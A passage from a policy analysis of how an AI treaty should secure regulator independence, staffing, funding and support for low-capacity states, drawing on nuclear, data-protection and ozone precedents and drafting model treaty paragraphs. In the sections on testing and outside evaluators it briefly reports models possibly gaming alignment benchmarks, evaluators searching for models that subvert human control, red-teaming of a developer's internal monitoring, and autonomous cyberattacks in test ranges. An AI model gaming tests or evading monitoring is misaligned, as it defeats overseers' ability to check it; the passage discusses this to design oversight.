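Both sides accept that politicians influence the NRC, but they disagree mainly about whether its internal checks can withstand that influence. Stein wrote before *Slaughter*, and the ruling weakens his case. The expert committee can only advise, and he acknowledges that commissioners can override the staff. If the President can replace the commissioners at will, these checks can expose a bad decision but cannot prevent it. But neither Mathews nor the roundtable identifies a reactor that the NRC has licensed against its staff's safety findings. One former official saw no immediate safety concern, but expected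 problems to appear after the people responsible had left government.

The evidence so far shows a loss of protection but does not yet show that safety has suffered. That is enough reason for the parties to an AI treaty to act, because they could not wait for an accident to prove that it had.

### China

China has separated nuclear regulation from promotion without making its regulator independent of the government. The National Nuclear Safety Administration sits inside the Ministry of Ecology and Environment, and one of the ministry's vice-ministers usually heads it. The main promoters are the National Energy Administration, which belongs to the state planning commission, and the state-owned companies that build and run most plants. The regulator's and promoters' lines of authority meet at the State Council, China's cabinet, which is a higher level than under the three American AI proposals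 of 2026.

The head of the administration has no comparable protection against dismissal. Even if a statute set a fixed term, the State Council would still appoint and remove vice-ministers, and the Party would still select senior officials through its own personnel system.

China has no equivalent regulator for frontier AI training. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads on generative AI under interim rules. It issued these in 2023 with six other bodies, including the planning commission and the industry ministry, which both promote AI. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt research and development that a firm does not offer to the public, so they do not require a developer to get a licence to train a model.

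The Cyberspace Administration of China can act against almost any firm. In 2021 it ordered app stores to remove Didi, the country's largest ride-hailing service, days after the company sold shares in New York. But it operates as one organisation with the office of a Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, so it is in no position to oppose the leadership.

### Three ways to word the clause

If a treaty required removal protection, the United States would have to amend its Constitution, stay out, or join in breach, since international law does not accept domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. China could comply by passing a statute that the Party would be free to disregard. The requirement would therefore exclude the United States, whose courts take such provisions seriously, and admit China, where it would change nothing. Even before *Slaughter*, it would have given regulators less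 protection than it appears to, as Hanson's dismissal shows.

Reservations would be easier to negotiate. A reservation lets a state join a treaty while excluding one of its terms, unless the treaty forbids this or the exclusion would defeat the treaty's purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows none to its articles, and the Council of Europe's AI convention allows only one, for federal states. With a reservation, the United States could exclude removal protection without accepting another obligation in its place, although its regulator would then have a greater need for other safeguards. China could call almost any safeguard unconstitutional, and no Chinese court would rule on the claim.

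The better option is to require other safeguards in exchange. A law that cannot forbid a President to interfere can still make interference slow, public and open to challenge. Congress probably has room to pass such a law, since the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies carry out their work. The NRC already has several of these safeguards, so its experience is one way to test them.

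### Testing the substitutes against the American case

Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) statute, at least three commissioners must be present and a majority must agree before the commission acts. A President who wants an unsafe licence approved may therefore have to replace several commissioners, with the Senate's consent. A President can also shrink a commission by removals alone. After the firings, the Federal Trade Commission had two members, both from the President's party, according to the National Law Review. The draft article bans unlicensed training, so a strict quorum would keep a commission that small from licensing any. But it would also keep the commission from halting a dangerous run. Stein describes a related problem at the NRC, where one of three remaining commissioners could block any action by withholding a vote. The treaty should require a majority to license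 training, but let a single member stop it for a short time.

Published reasons are useful only if the regulator cannot decide to withhold them. Commissioners at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have traditionally explained their votes in writing, but one participant at the Columbia roundtable expected the agency to start treating those votes as internal documents, which the public might not see for 20 or 25 years. The treaty should require the AI regulator to publish its leaders' votes and reasons with the technical staff's recommendation, so that outsiders can tell when the leaders have overruled the staff.

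A record of outside contacts would cover the White House as well as promotional bodies. The NRC's ban on private communications in contested licensing cases may already cover the White House, since a federal appeals court held in 1993 that a similar ban at another agency applied to the President's staff. *Slaughter* may have weakened that precedent. The larger gap at the NRC is in rulemaking. One former official pointed out that the public would not know how a rulemaking dispute with the White House ended. A total ban on presidential instructions is probably unrealistic now, but the treaty could require any instruction to be written and public.

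Mathews considers the courts the most powerful remaining check. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what a statute means, so a President cannot stretch the NRC's safety duties by ordering a convenient interpretation. But he warns that courts usually act after the event and have little technical expertise. With AI, it is also harder to find someone who can sue. People who live near a reactor can challenge its licence, but an AI model has no equivalent local group, and American courts often reject claims from people who face only the same risk as everyone else. The treaty should give a public body outside the national executive a right to challenge licences, and leave time for a challenge before training starts, though national courts may still limit that right.

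A duty to report dismissals is a modest safeguard, and past practice suggests that a President may ignore it. US law requires the President to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before removing an inspector general, an agency's internal watchdog. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 without that notice. A treaty duty to inform other governments after a dismissal would not delay it, which makes the duty easier to reconcile with *Slaughter*. Those governments would also notice if no report came.

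The expert committee is the part of Stein's account that applies best to AI. A similar body could examine each application to train a model and publish its advice. Because it would not license or punish anyone, Congress might be able to protect its members from removal.

These safeguards would have made pressure on the NRC more visible and somewhat slower, but they would not have saved Hanson's job. They would achieve less in China, where courts and the press cannot openly oppose the Party. In such a state, the best substitute is to admit foreign inspectors who can repeat a safety test, because they do not rely on the regulator to resist political pressure. The United States should accept the same access, because its own regulator would be weaker than paragraph 3 requires and China is unlikely to agree to a one-sided rule.

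An illustrative fourth paragraph, on equivalent safeguards, could read:

> 4\. (a) If a host State's constitution prevents it from protecting the regulator's leaders from removal or from instructions by the head of government, the State may apply this paragraph in place of the corresponding parts of paragraph 3. It shall publish a declaration naming the constitutional provision or ruling. All other safeguards in paragraph 3 continue to apply.
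>
> (b) At least five members shall lead the regulator. It shall grant a licence only if members holding a majority of all seats, including vacant ones, vote in favour. Any one member may order a halt to training for up to 14 days.
>
> (c) A technical committee with no power to license or enforce shall examine every application and publish its advice. The State shall protect the committee's members from removal as far as its constitution allows.
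>
> (d) At least 21 days before licensed training begins, the regulator shall publish its decision, each member's vote and reasons, and its staff's recommendation. It may leave out information the law protects as secret, but shall give the full text to reviewers under this Agreement.
>
> (e) The regulator shall record every outside communication about a pending rule or decision, including any from the head of government, and publish the record with the result, subject to the same protection for secret information. It shall act on an instruction only if the instruction is in writing and the regulator has published it.
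>
> (f) The State shall allow an independent court to review both the grant and the refusal of a licence, and to suspend training during the review. It shall give the right to request that review to at least one public body outside the national executive's control.
>
> (g) The State shall inform the Secretariat within 14 days, with reasons, whenever it removes a leader of the regulator or changes the rules on who may instruct or overrule the regulator. The Secretariat shall inform all Parties.
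>
> (h) Inspectors under this Agreement may observe and repeat any test on which a licence depends. If reviewers find that the State has no court able to act independently under subparagraph (f), the regulator shall not grant a licence until the inspectors have confirmed the test results in writing.

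## Setting staff, technical means and budget

A regulator also needs equipment to test frontier models and staff who can examine them. A government can obey every rule in paragraphs 3 and 4 and still make its regulator ineffective by providing too little of both. Treaties usually address this danger only by requiring "adequate" resources.

### What "adequate" means in existing texts

Article 8(1) of the Convention on Nuclear Safety requires states to give their regulator adequate resources "to fulfil its assigned responsibilities". The convention gives no figures, but it ties resources to the regulator's responsibilities. Those include licensing, inspection and enforcement under Article 7, so a state cannot excuse a lack of inspectors by saying that its regulator only reviews paperwork. Still, each state judges how many inspectors are enough, and the other parties mostly learn what it chooses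 to report.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* gives little detail about the agency's resources. It covers finances in two sentences, which state that the agency had "sufficient funds to meet program needs" on 1 October 2024 and a total budget of $944.1 million for fiscal 2025, including the money for its inspector general. It does not explain how the agency decided that its funds were sufficient. About three pages on human resources follow, covering recruitment, training and a software tool, still in development, that would match employees to projects. These pages do not give the number of employees, although many experienced staff left the agency in the year it wrote the report.

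If a state is candid, reviewers can find a shortage even when the treaty sets no figure for resources. At the April 2026 review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, Switzerland's one "key challenge" was the long-term availability of technical expertise, according to *CNS Review Meeting 2026*, a notice from the Swiss nuclear regulator, ENSI. Switzerland is rich and has run reactors since 1969, so money is evidently not the only constraint.

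The EU AI Act is more specific. Under paragraph 3 of Article 70, as the AI Act Service Desk reproduces it, national authorities must have adequate technical, financial and human resources, and infrastructure. They also need enough staff "permanently available" with expertise in seven fields:

- AI itself
- data and computing
- privacy
- cybersecurity
- fundamental rights
- dangers to health and safety
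- the relevant standards and laws

Each state must reassess its requirements every year. Under paragraph 6, it must report to the Commission every two years on its authorities' money and staff, and on whether these are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to a board of member states' representatives, which may make recommendations.

This is better than Article 8(1), because a reviewer can ask who covers cybersecurity and expect a name. But the state still assesses itself, and AI can change a lot in the two years between reports. The first reports were due on 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for designating the authorities. Most states missed that deadline, so they had few complete authorities to report on, and the next reports are not due until August 2027. Neither paragraph covers the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the frontier developers.

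General resourcing standards have been in use longest in data protection law. The GDPR requires states to provide the staff, money and premises "necessary" for their authorities' tasks. In 2020, two years after the law took effect, the browser company Brave found that only five of 28 national authorities had more than ten technical specialists, and that half had budgets of €5 million or less. Brave was not neutral, since it competes with Google and had complaints pending against Google. But in 2024 the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights also found that most authorities lacked resources, after interviewing officials from those of all 27 member states. Courts strictly enforce the GDPR's rules on independence, but its rule on resources has had much less effect, probably because judges can more easily tell whether a minister has instructed an authority than whether the authority has too few engineers.

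### Four ways to write the duty

A **bare standard** such as "adequate" or "necessary" suits every state and never goes out of date. It is also the easiest to negotiate but hard to enforce, because two governments can agree on the word while intending very different budgets.

A list of required skills prevents a state from staffing its regulator entirely with lawyers. The AI Act's phrase "permanently available" is worth copying because it rules out hiring consultants for each case, some of whom may also work for developers. However, a list of skills does not set the number of staff. An authority with one specialist in each of seven fields could claim to comply, but it would have too few specialists if two developers applied for licences in the same month.

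A requirement for a **fixed number** of staff is the simplest to check. But the same number would be too high for a state with a single data centre and too low for the United States, and finance ministries would tend to treat the minimum as the target. A government could also meet the requirement by hiring junior staff. Britain's Financial Services Authority had a large staff but did not prevent the financial crisis, which suggests that headcount is a poor measure of a regulator's effectiveness.

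The treaty can set a **list of tasks** the regulator must be able to do, such as repeating a developer's safety tests during training. Outsiders can ask the regulator to demonstrate that it can do them. The duty also grows automatically with the workload, since a regulator that can review three models a year is inadequate once developers submit ten.

Some of a regulator's most important tasks have no accepted method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent". Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but she notes that outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to game the benchmarks. If a treaty required every regulator to measure the risk that a model escapes human control, states would comply with tests that mean little, because nobody can yet measure that risk reliably.

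This limits what belongs on the list, but the method still works. A regulator can show that it can repeat a test, search training records, question engineers or reach a site within a day. Where no reliable measurement exists, its task can be to publish what it tried and how uncertain it remains. The treaty should therefore define the duty by tasks, set out in an annex that the parties can revise, and add a short list of skills. Each state should base its staff numbers on its own published workload.

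### What testing a frontier model takes

Evaluators used to receive a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late, because developers use models internally long before release and a misaligned one could do serious harm inside the company. Much of the risk also depends on the developer's monitoring and procedures, which a tester cannot see by questioning the model. A regulator that follows this advice needs enough staff to spend months at each developer.

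Recent projects show roughly how much labour is involved. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly 28 person-weeks, and included some fifteen interviews. It covered one question at one company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert human control, which will take about 100 person-weeks if all six work full time. Smaller exercises can also be useful. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and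 security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Governments have trouble hiring AI specialists. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, which is high for the British civil service. The ordinary American federal pay scale stopped at $195,200, while frontier developers were offering base salaries above $300,000, plus shares, for comparable research jobs. A regulator does not have to match the developers, because some specialists will accept less for public service, but it needs permission to exceed normal government pay.

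Existing public AI bodies vary widely in staff and budget. In 2025 the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff, not all of whom worked on enforcement. In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that later became the Commerce Department's AI standards centre. The UK institute had the most money for testing, but it does not license, inspect or penalise anyone, and its budget was less than a tenth of the US nuclear regulator's.

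The recent work of the UK institute, AISI, shows what a government can do with money on that scale. AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model tries to carry out a whole attack by itself. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these attacks, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. AISI inferred that the recent gains in cyber abilities were not limited to one family of models, which a developer testing only its own models could not have found out.

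The ranges lack the active defenders and security tools of a well-protected real network, as AISI acknowledges, so a model that completes a range might still fail against a bank's network.

Experts have to build each test range, and it quickly becomes outdated. Once models solve a range every time, it can no longer be used to tell which of them is more dangerous, so the regulator has to pay for new tests continuously. A laboratory funded by a one-off grant would soon have obsolete equipment.

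Security is a further cost. METR had two security incidents in 2026, which METR (2026) called "near-misses". In March attackers stole a key to public models and used up its credits, and in May others probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint left open by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. A national regulator would be a more attractive target because it would hold the secrets of several competing developers. If its security were weak, developers would have a fair reason to resist handing anything over, which would reduce the regulator's access.

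### Access from a firm and access by law

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators into their offices, going further than any law required. The terms of that access are the best evidence of what a regulator would lack if it relied on companies' permission.

Anthropic's terms are more generous. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, so that evaluators would understand the company's systems nearly as well as the company does. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

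A developer can remove the evidence from an outside assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. This is a legitimate concern, and METR was free to disclose that redactions had been made, but the public has to trust METR's judgement without seeing its basis.

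The amount withheld can also vary between projects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, noted that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond the stated exceptions.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access. The pilot programme that followed in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has published its conditions in unusual detail.

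Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can also request redactions, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo considers such models a reason to look inside a company. Transluce can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

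Apollo accepted a different restriction, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). It may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but considers it well short of Altman's promise.

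Paragraph 1 of the draft article would let a regulator demand the records, choose its own inspectors and return the following week without negotiating. It would still withhold trade secrets from the public, but under paragraph 3 the regulator, not the firm, would decide what to leave out. If it found a serious danger, it could halt the training run, whereas an outside evaluator can only warn people.

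A firm can also end a voluntary arrangement. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He also considers METR understaffed and too close to the company, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison fits the daily work, but bank supervisors get their authority from statute. Gyges also writes that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. That seems too harsh, since Anthropic later let METR tell readers when evidence had been redacted.

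Voluntary access has one advantage over compelled access. Engineers may talk more freely to visiting researchers than to officials who can fine their employer, and a firm under legal compulsion may answer only the exact question asked. A regulator can therefore use outside evaluators, provided that their contract with the firm does not limit what the regulator itself may see.

### A staffing example

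The following invented figures show how a state could turn a list of tasks into a budget that outsiders can check. Suppose a regulator expects to review 12 models a year, at 40 person-weeks each, and carry out six inspections, at 20 person-weeks each. Rule-making, court cases, security and all other work take another 440 person-weeks. Each employee works 44 weeks a year and costs $300,000, including overheads. Computing costs $5 million. The second column doubles the number of reviews.

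| | 12 reviews | 24 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Model reviews (person-weeks) | 480 | 960 |
| Inspections (person-weeks) | 120 | 120 |
| Other work (person-weeks) | 440 | 440 |
| Total (person-weeks) | 1,040 | 1,520 |
| Staff needed | 24 | 35 |
| Cost of staff | $7.2 million | $10.5 million |
| Computing | $5 million | $5 million |
| Total cost | $12.2 million | $15.5 million |

Doubling the number of reviews raises the total cost by only about a quarter, partly because computing costs stay at $5 million in the example. If computing costs also doubled, the total would be $20.5 million.

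If reviews double and the government does not fund more staff, the regulator's 24 employees can give each review about 21 person-weeks instead of 40. If reviews stay at 12 but six of the 24 posts are empty, the remaining 18 people supply 792 person-weeks. Inspections and other work still take 560, which leaves 232 for reviews, or about 19 each. Losing a quarter of the staff therefore cuts the time for each review by about half. The regulator would still issue 12 decisions on time, so its annual report might not show the reduction.

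A treaty should therefore require the regulator to publish the time it planned and spent on each kind of task. A government could evade this by planning for shallow reviews, so reviewers need to compare planned times between countries. Forty person-weeks for a review may already be too few, since Apollo's pilot at OpenAI could take 100. At 100 person-weeks each, 12 reviews would need 40 staff.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a host state. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is at least $200 million a year each, about 16 times the cost of the invented regulator. But both companies will be looking for the same specialists as the regulator, which will lose them if it cannot pay competitively.

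### Where the money comes from

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it and has conceded that pooled or government funding would be better. A state's main domestic sources of funding for its regulator are the general budget, licence fees and a levy on the industry, and each gives somebody a way to put pressure on the regulator.

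**Appropriations**, the sums that a legislature votes each year, keep the regulator independent of the firms but leave it dependent on politicians. Ireland supervises many of the largest American technology companies for the whole EU because their European headquarters are there. For 2020, its data protection authority received a budget increase of €1.6 million, less than a third of what it had requested. A state that profits from hosting an industry has a reason to delay funding its supervision, and this matters even without proof that the government meant to protect the companies. The authority's budget has since grown considerably, which suggests that the early shortage was a choice.

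Some regulators have a permanent source of funds instead. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2024. The United States could therefore protect an AI regulator's funding even though it can no longer protect the regulator's leaders from dismissal. But in February 2025 the bureau's new acting head, whom the President had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. Five months later Congress cut the maximum it could draw by almost half. An AI regulator's money should arrive automatically, so that a compliant leader cannot cut off funding by not requesting it.

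**Licence fees** shift a regulator's costs to the firms it regulates. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover its costs, except those of certain excluded activities, from applicants and licence holders through hourly charges for reviews and annual fees. The industry therefore pays for most of the $944.1 million budget, but the White House and Congress control its size. As the NRC explains, its request goes first to the White House budget office, and the President then submits the budget to Congress. The NRC cannot spend the fees until Congress appropriates the money. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 also lowered the hourly rate for companies that want to build advanced reactors.

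Funding a regulator through fees is riskier when firms can choose their regulator. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and in 2007 Countrywide, a large lender, switched to it from another regulator. The largest bank it supervised, Washington Mutual, supplied between 12 and 15 per cent of its revenue. A Senate inquiry found that the office's examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual over five years, but that the office had not forced the bank to correct them. The bank failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. AI developers could similarly switch regulators by moving their training runs, and the fees they pay, to another country.

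Firms that pay a fee for each application also want quick answers. American drug companies pay much of the cost of reviewing their products, and in return the Food and Drug Administration accepts deadlines negotiated with the industry. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems. The agency's staff disputed the data, so the effect is uncertain, but the deadlines clearly give the agency an incentive to finish on time.

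Fee income also varies with the number of applications, even though much of a regulator's work doesn't depend on it. In the invented example, 12 applicants would each pay about $1.02 million. If only six applied, income would fall to $6.1 million, but the regulator would still need 19 staff and its computers, which would cost $10.7 million. It would have to cut inspections or hope for more applicants, and a regulator's budget should not depend on growth in an activity it may need to stop.

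A **levy on turnover** provides steadier income, because firms pay whether or not they apply for anything. If the developers and computing providers in the example have a combined turnover of $20 billion, a levy of about 0.06 per cent covers the budget of $12.2 million. With twice as many reviews, the rate rises to about 0.08 per cent. Few firms would move abroad because of a charge that small, although regulation itself might lead them to move.

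If developers are charged a fee to fund the regulator, the base of the fee matters more than the rate. The EU charges very large online platforms for their supervision but caps the fee at 0.05 per cent of worldwide annual net income, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. Profit is a poor base for AI because a frontier developer can lose billions of dollars a year while training highly capable models. A fee based on turnover would also miss some developers, since a laboratory may raise billions from investors before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, an American company, was in that position in 2025. A minimum charge based on the computing used for training would cover such firms.

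The fee formula also has to be in the law itself. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fees the Commission had set for Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set out its method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court kept the fees in place for a time so that the Commission could correct this. A new AI regulator that lost such a case might not survive a year without income.

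A levy still lets a dominant firm put pressure on the regulator. If a single developer has $12 billion of the $20 billion in turnover, it pays $7.3 million of the regulator's $12.2 million budget. It could withhold payment during a dispute or threaten to leave. The simplest remedy is for the state to collect the levy and pay the regulator its full budget however much it collects, with the treasury covering any shortfall. That gives power back to the finance ministry, so the budget should cover several years.

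Politicians should still be able to refuse an extravagant budget request, but only in public. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, must send its budget request to Congress and the White House at the same time, so anyone can compare what the regulator wanted with what the President proposed. An AI treaty could require the same at little cost, even of states that reject the levy.

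On balance, a levy with a state guarantee and a multi-year budget leaves the fewest openings to use funding to put pressure on the regulator. A treaty must forbid any payment that depends on the outcome of a decision, but it need not require a levy, since a country with one small developer may find it easier to fund its regulator from taxes. Low-capacity states may need outside money or shared staff, but a host state that collects taxes from frontier developers can pay for its own regulator.

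An illustrative fifth paragraph, on resources, could read:

> 5\. (a) Each host State shall give its regulator the staff, computing, premises and money it needs to perform the tasks in the Annex on Regulatory Tasks for every developer and site it supervises. At a minimum, the regulator shall be able to:
>
> (i) repeat a developer's main safety tests and run its own, both during training and before release;
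>
> (ii) examine training, monitoring and computing records, and interview the staff responsible for them;
>
> (iii) begin inspecting any site within 24 hours of deciding to do so;
>
> (iv) order a developer, at any hour, to halt training; and
>
> (v) protect models and secret information to the standard in that Annex.
>
> (b) The regulator's permanent staff shall include experts in machine learning, cybersecurity, computing hardware and law, and in each hazard listed in that Annex. Contractors may assist them but shall not make decisions. The State shall allow the regulator to pay these experts more than ordinary public pay scales permit.
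>
> (c) No agreement with a developer shall limit the regulator's access, its choice of staff or its right to publish.
>
> (d) The regulator shall publish each year the number of reviews and inspections, the person-weeks it planned and spent on each kind of task, its filled and vacant posts, and its opinion on whether its resources are adequate. It shall send this report to the Secretariat.
>
> (e) The State shall set the regulator's budget for at least three years at a time. On the day the regulator sends its budget request to the government, it shall also send the request to the legislature and publish it. The State shall not reduce the budget within that period unless the regulator's workload has fallen in proportion.
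>
> (f) The State may recover the cost through a levy on developers and providers of computing, under a formula set by law. No payment shall depend on the outcome of a decision. The State shall pay the regulator its full budget in quarterly instalments, without requiring a request and whether or not it has collected the levy.
>
> (g) If applications exceed what the regulator planned for, the State shall provide the additional resources within 90 days. Until they arrive, the regulator shall postpone applications rather than shorten its reviews.
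>
> (h) A Party that is not a host State shall give its competent authority the means to perform that Party's duties.

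## States that cannot build a regulator alone

Many states that join an AI treaty could not fill the posts in paragraph 5 even if they funded them, because few of their people have the skills. Most of these states also have no frontier developer to supervise. They need duties they can perform now and a way to take on more if an AI industry develops there.

### What a low-capacity state would have to supervise

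A state without a frontier developer may still have large data centres. In May 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced plans for one in Kenya, whose data protection office was less than four years old. Chips may also pass through such a state's ports on their way to other countries. In July 2025, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or tranship advanced American AI chips, after reports that traders were sending them on to China.

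Firms can also move to a small country quickly. The Bahamas passed a law for digital-asset businesses in 2020, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX moved its headquarters there from Hong Kong in September 2021. FTX collapsed fourteen months later with billions of dollars in customers' money missing, and a small national regulator had to help deal with one of the largest financial frauds in recent history. An AI developer could move its registered office and managers just as quickly and rent computing power in existing data centers.

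To do this, a state needs customs officers who can recognise a shipment of chips, and staff who can count servers, compare them with a register, and find out who owns and rents them. It does not have to test frontier models.

### Duties that depend on what a state hosts

Chemical weapons law already grades duties this way. The initial measures apply to every party, and the OPCW's "additional measures" apply to states that have chemical weapons or plants they must declare. An AI treaty could have three levels.

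| What the state hosts | Duties |
|---|---|
| Nothing above the treaty's thresholds | A contact point, a law against unlicensed training, and power to demand information from firms |
| Medium-sized computing sites, or a substantial trade in AI chips | The same, plus a register of sites, owners and main customers, customs checks on chips, and access for inspectors |
| A frontier developer or a very large computing site | A full regulator under paragraphs 1 to 5 |

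The registration threshold has to be realistic. MIRI's draft treaty would require registration of any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, which would put almost every state with a well-equipped research university on the middle level.

Grading states' duties could open a loophole if a developer refused a licence in one country moved to another with fewer duties. A training run in a state on the lowest level would be illegal, because no regulator could license it, but the developer might still gain a great deal if nobody there noticed.

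The developer could also split the run among three states, renting a site in each that is just below the size that counts as very large. All three governments could then truthfully report that they host no very large site. To prevent this, the treaty has to add up all the computing that one developer controls or uses for the same run across all countries, and treat each of the three as a host state.

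A very large data centre takes a year or more to build and needs a power connection, so the government knows about it well in advance. But filling an existing building with chips may take only weeks, so the stricter duties should begin when a firm orders or imports the chips.

Finally, a government that wants the investment has a reason to understate a site's size. The treaty's secretariat should therefore decide which level applies, and it can check the state's figures against export records from the countries that sell the chips. Neither a graded duty nor a uniform one would solve the problem of developers who move to a state outside the treaty.

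### What holds these states back

In 2025 a few states told the OPCW that they struggled even to assess their own compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention. They had too few staff, high turnover, too little technical expertise and inadequate records of earlier officials' work. The OPCW's report gives further reasons why national laws to implement the convention are late. Some governments have more urgent problems. Elections bring in new ministers who need the convention explained from the beginning. Ministries disagree, or do not know what the others are doing. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia had abandoned earlier drafts and planned to start again.

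States have similar trouble implementing the biological weapons treaty. CBW Events, a publisher that follows meetings on these treaties, mentions that parliamentary time is hard to find and that some laws go unenforced for lack of resources. Money would help with enforcement and staff turnover, but it would do little to advance a bill that parliament considers unimportant.

A regulator can take years to start work after a law creates it, as data protection in Africa shows. Angola passed its data protection law in 2011, and its authority began work in 2019. Lesotho also passed its law in 2011 and still had no commission more than a decade later. Uganda placed its data protection office under the government's information technology agency, which saves money but means the office supervises the agency that houses it.

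A young authority may also be unable to make a foreign firm obey. In May 2023 Kenya's data protection office told the company behind Worldcoin, a project that scanned people's irises in return for cryptocurrency, to stop collecting data. The office had the law on its side, but TechCrunch reported that the scanning continued until the interior ministry, which could call on the police, suspended it in August.

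Some developing countries can build a regulator alone. Nigeria's competition authority, for example, fined Meta $220 million in 2024 after an investigation with the country's data protection body. Eligibility for help should therefore depend on a state's income and staff rather than on whether it is classed as a developing country.

Countries have less experience with AI regulators. Peru's AI law of 2023 made a secretariat in the prime minister's office responsible for both supervising and promoting AI. Kazakhstan formed a ministry for AI and digital development in 2025. A government with few specialists will want them all in one place. Paragraph 2 permits a state that hosts no large site to keep them in a single ministry, provided that supervision and promotion stay separate.

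### Paying for a national office

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is the best-known case of a treaty that pays for national officials. Richer parties contribute to its Multilateral Fund, and a committee with seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries decides how to spend the money. Since 1992 the fund has helped pay for ozone offices in developing countries, which typically run import licensing and report the country's data.

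The grants are small. The protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) reports that the fund has approved about $210 million for these offices in total, roughly 5 per cent of all its spending. According to TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), a country receives at least $60,000 a year, and the offices will need $44.9 million from 2027 to 2029, or about $104,000 a year for each of the 144 countries the fund supports. A UN programme that helps the offices' staff, partly through regional networks where ozone officials meet and compare their work, would cost another $39.4 million, nearly as much as the offices themselves.

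The treaty's parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, and almost all have met their first targets for the newer refrigerants called HFCs, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) and its report on the parties' latest meeting. Some of the credit belongs to industry, which found substitutes, to the fund, which paid factories to convert, and to the protocol's restrictions on trade with countries outside it. TEAP calls the offices instrumental, but it is itself one of the treaty's bodies. The record does show that a fund can keep small offices running for more than thirty years, while most aid projects end after a few.

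The fund's income is less secure. According to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), TEAP estimated before the parties met in Kigali in November 2026 that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. The parties agreed on $695 million, of which $360 million was new money, down from $525.6 million in the previous three years. The Ozone Secretariat called the $695 million adequate, although it is between 41 and 57 per cent of the estimate. The offices take such a small share that the fund could protect them from the cut, but an AI fund that paid for laboratories as well as officials would find this harder.

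Small countries also have costs that do not shrink with their workload. In TEAP's analysis of how individual countries planned to spend their first HFC grants, the four smallest allotted between 38 and 63 per cent to basics such as licensing rules, customs procedures and training materials, which a country needs however little refrigerant it uses. TEAP examined only one country of each size, so the percentages are indicative. An AI fund that paid states in proportion to the computing they host would leave the smallest unable to set up a register.

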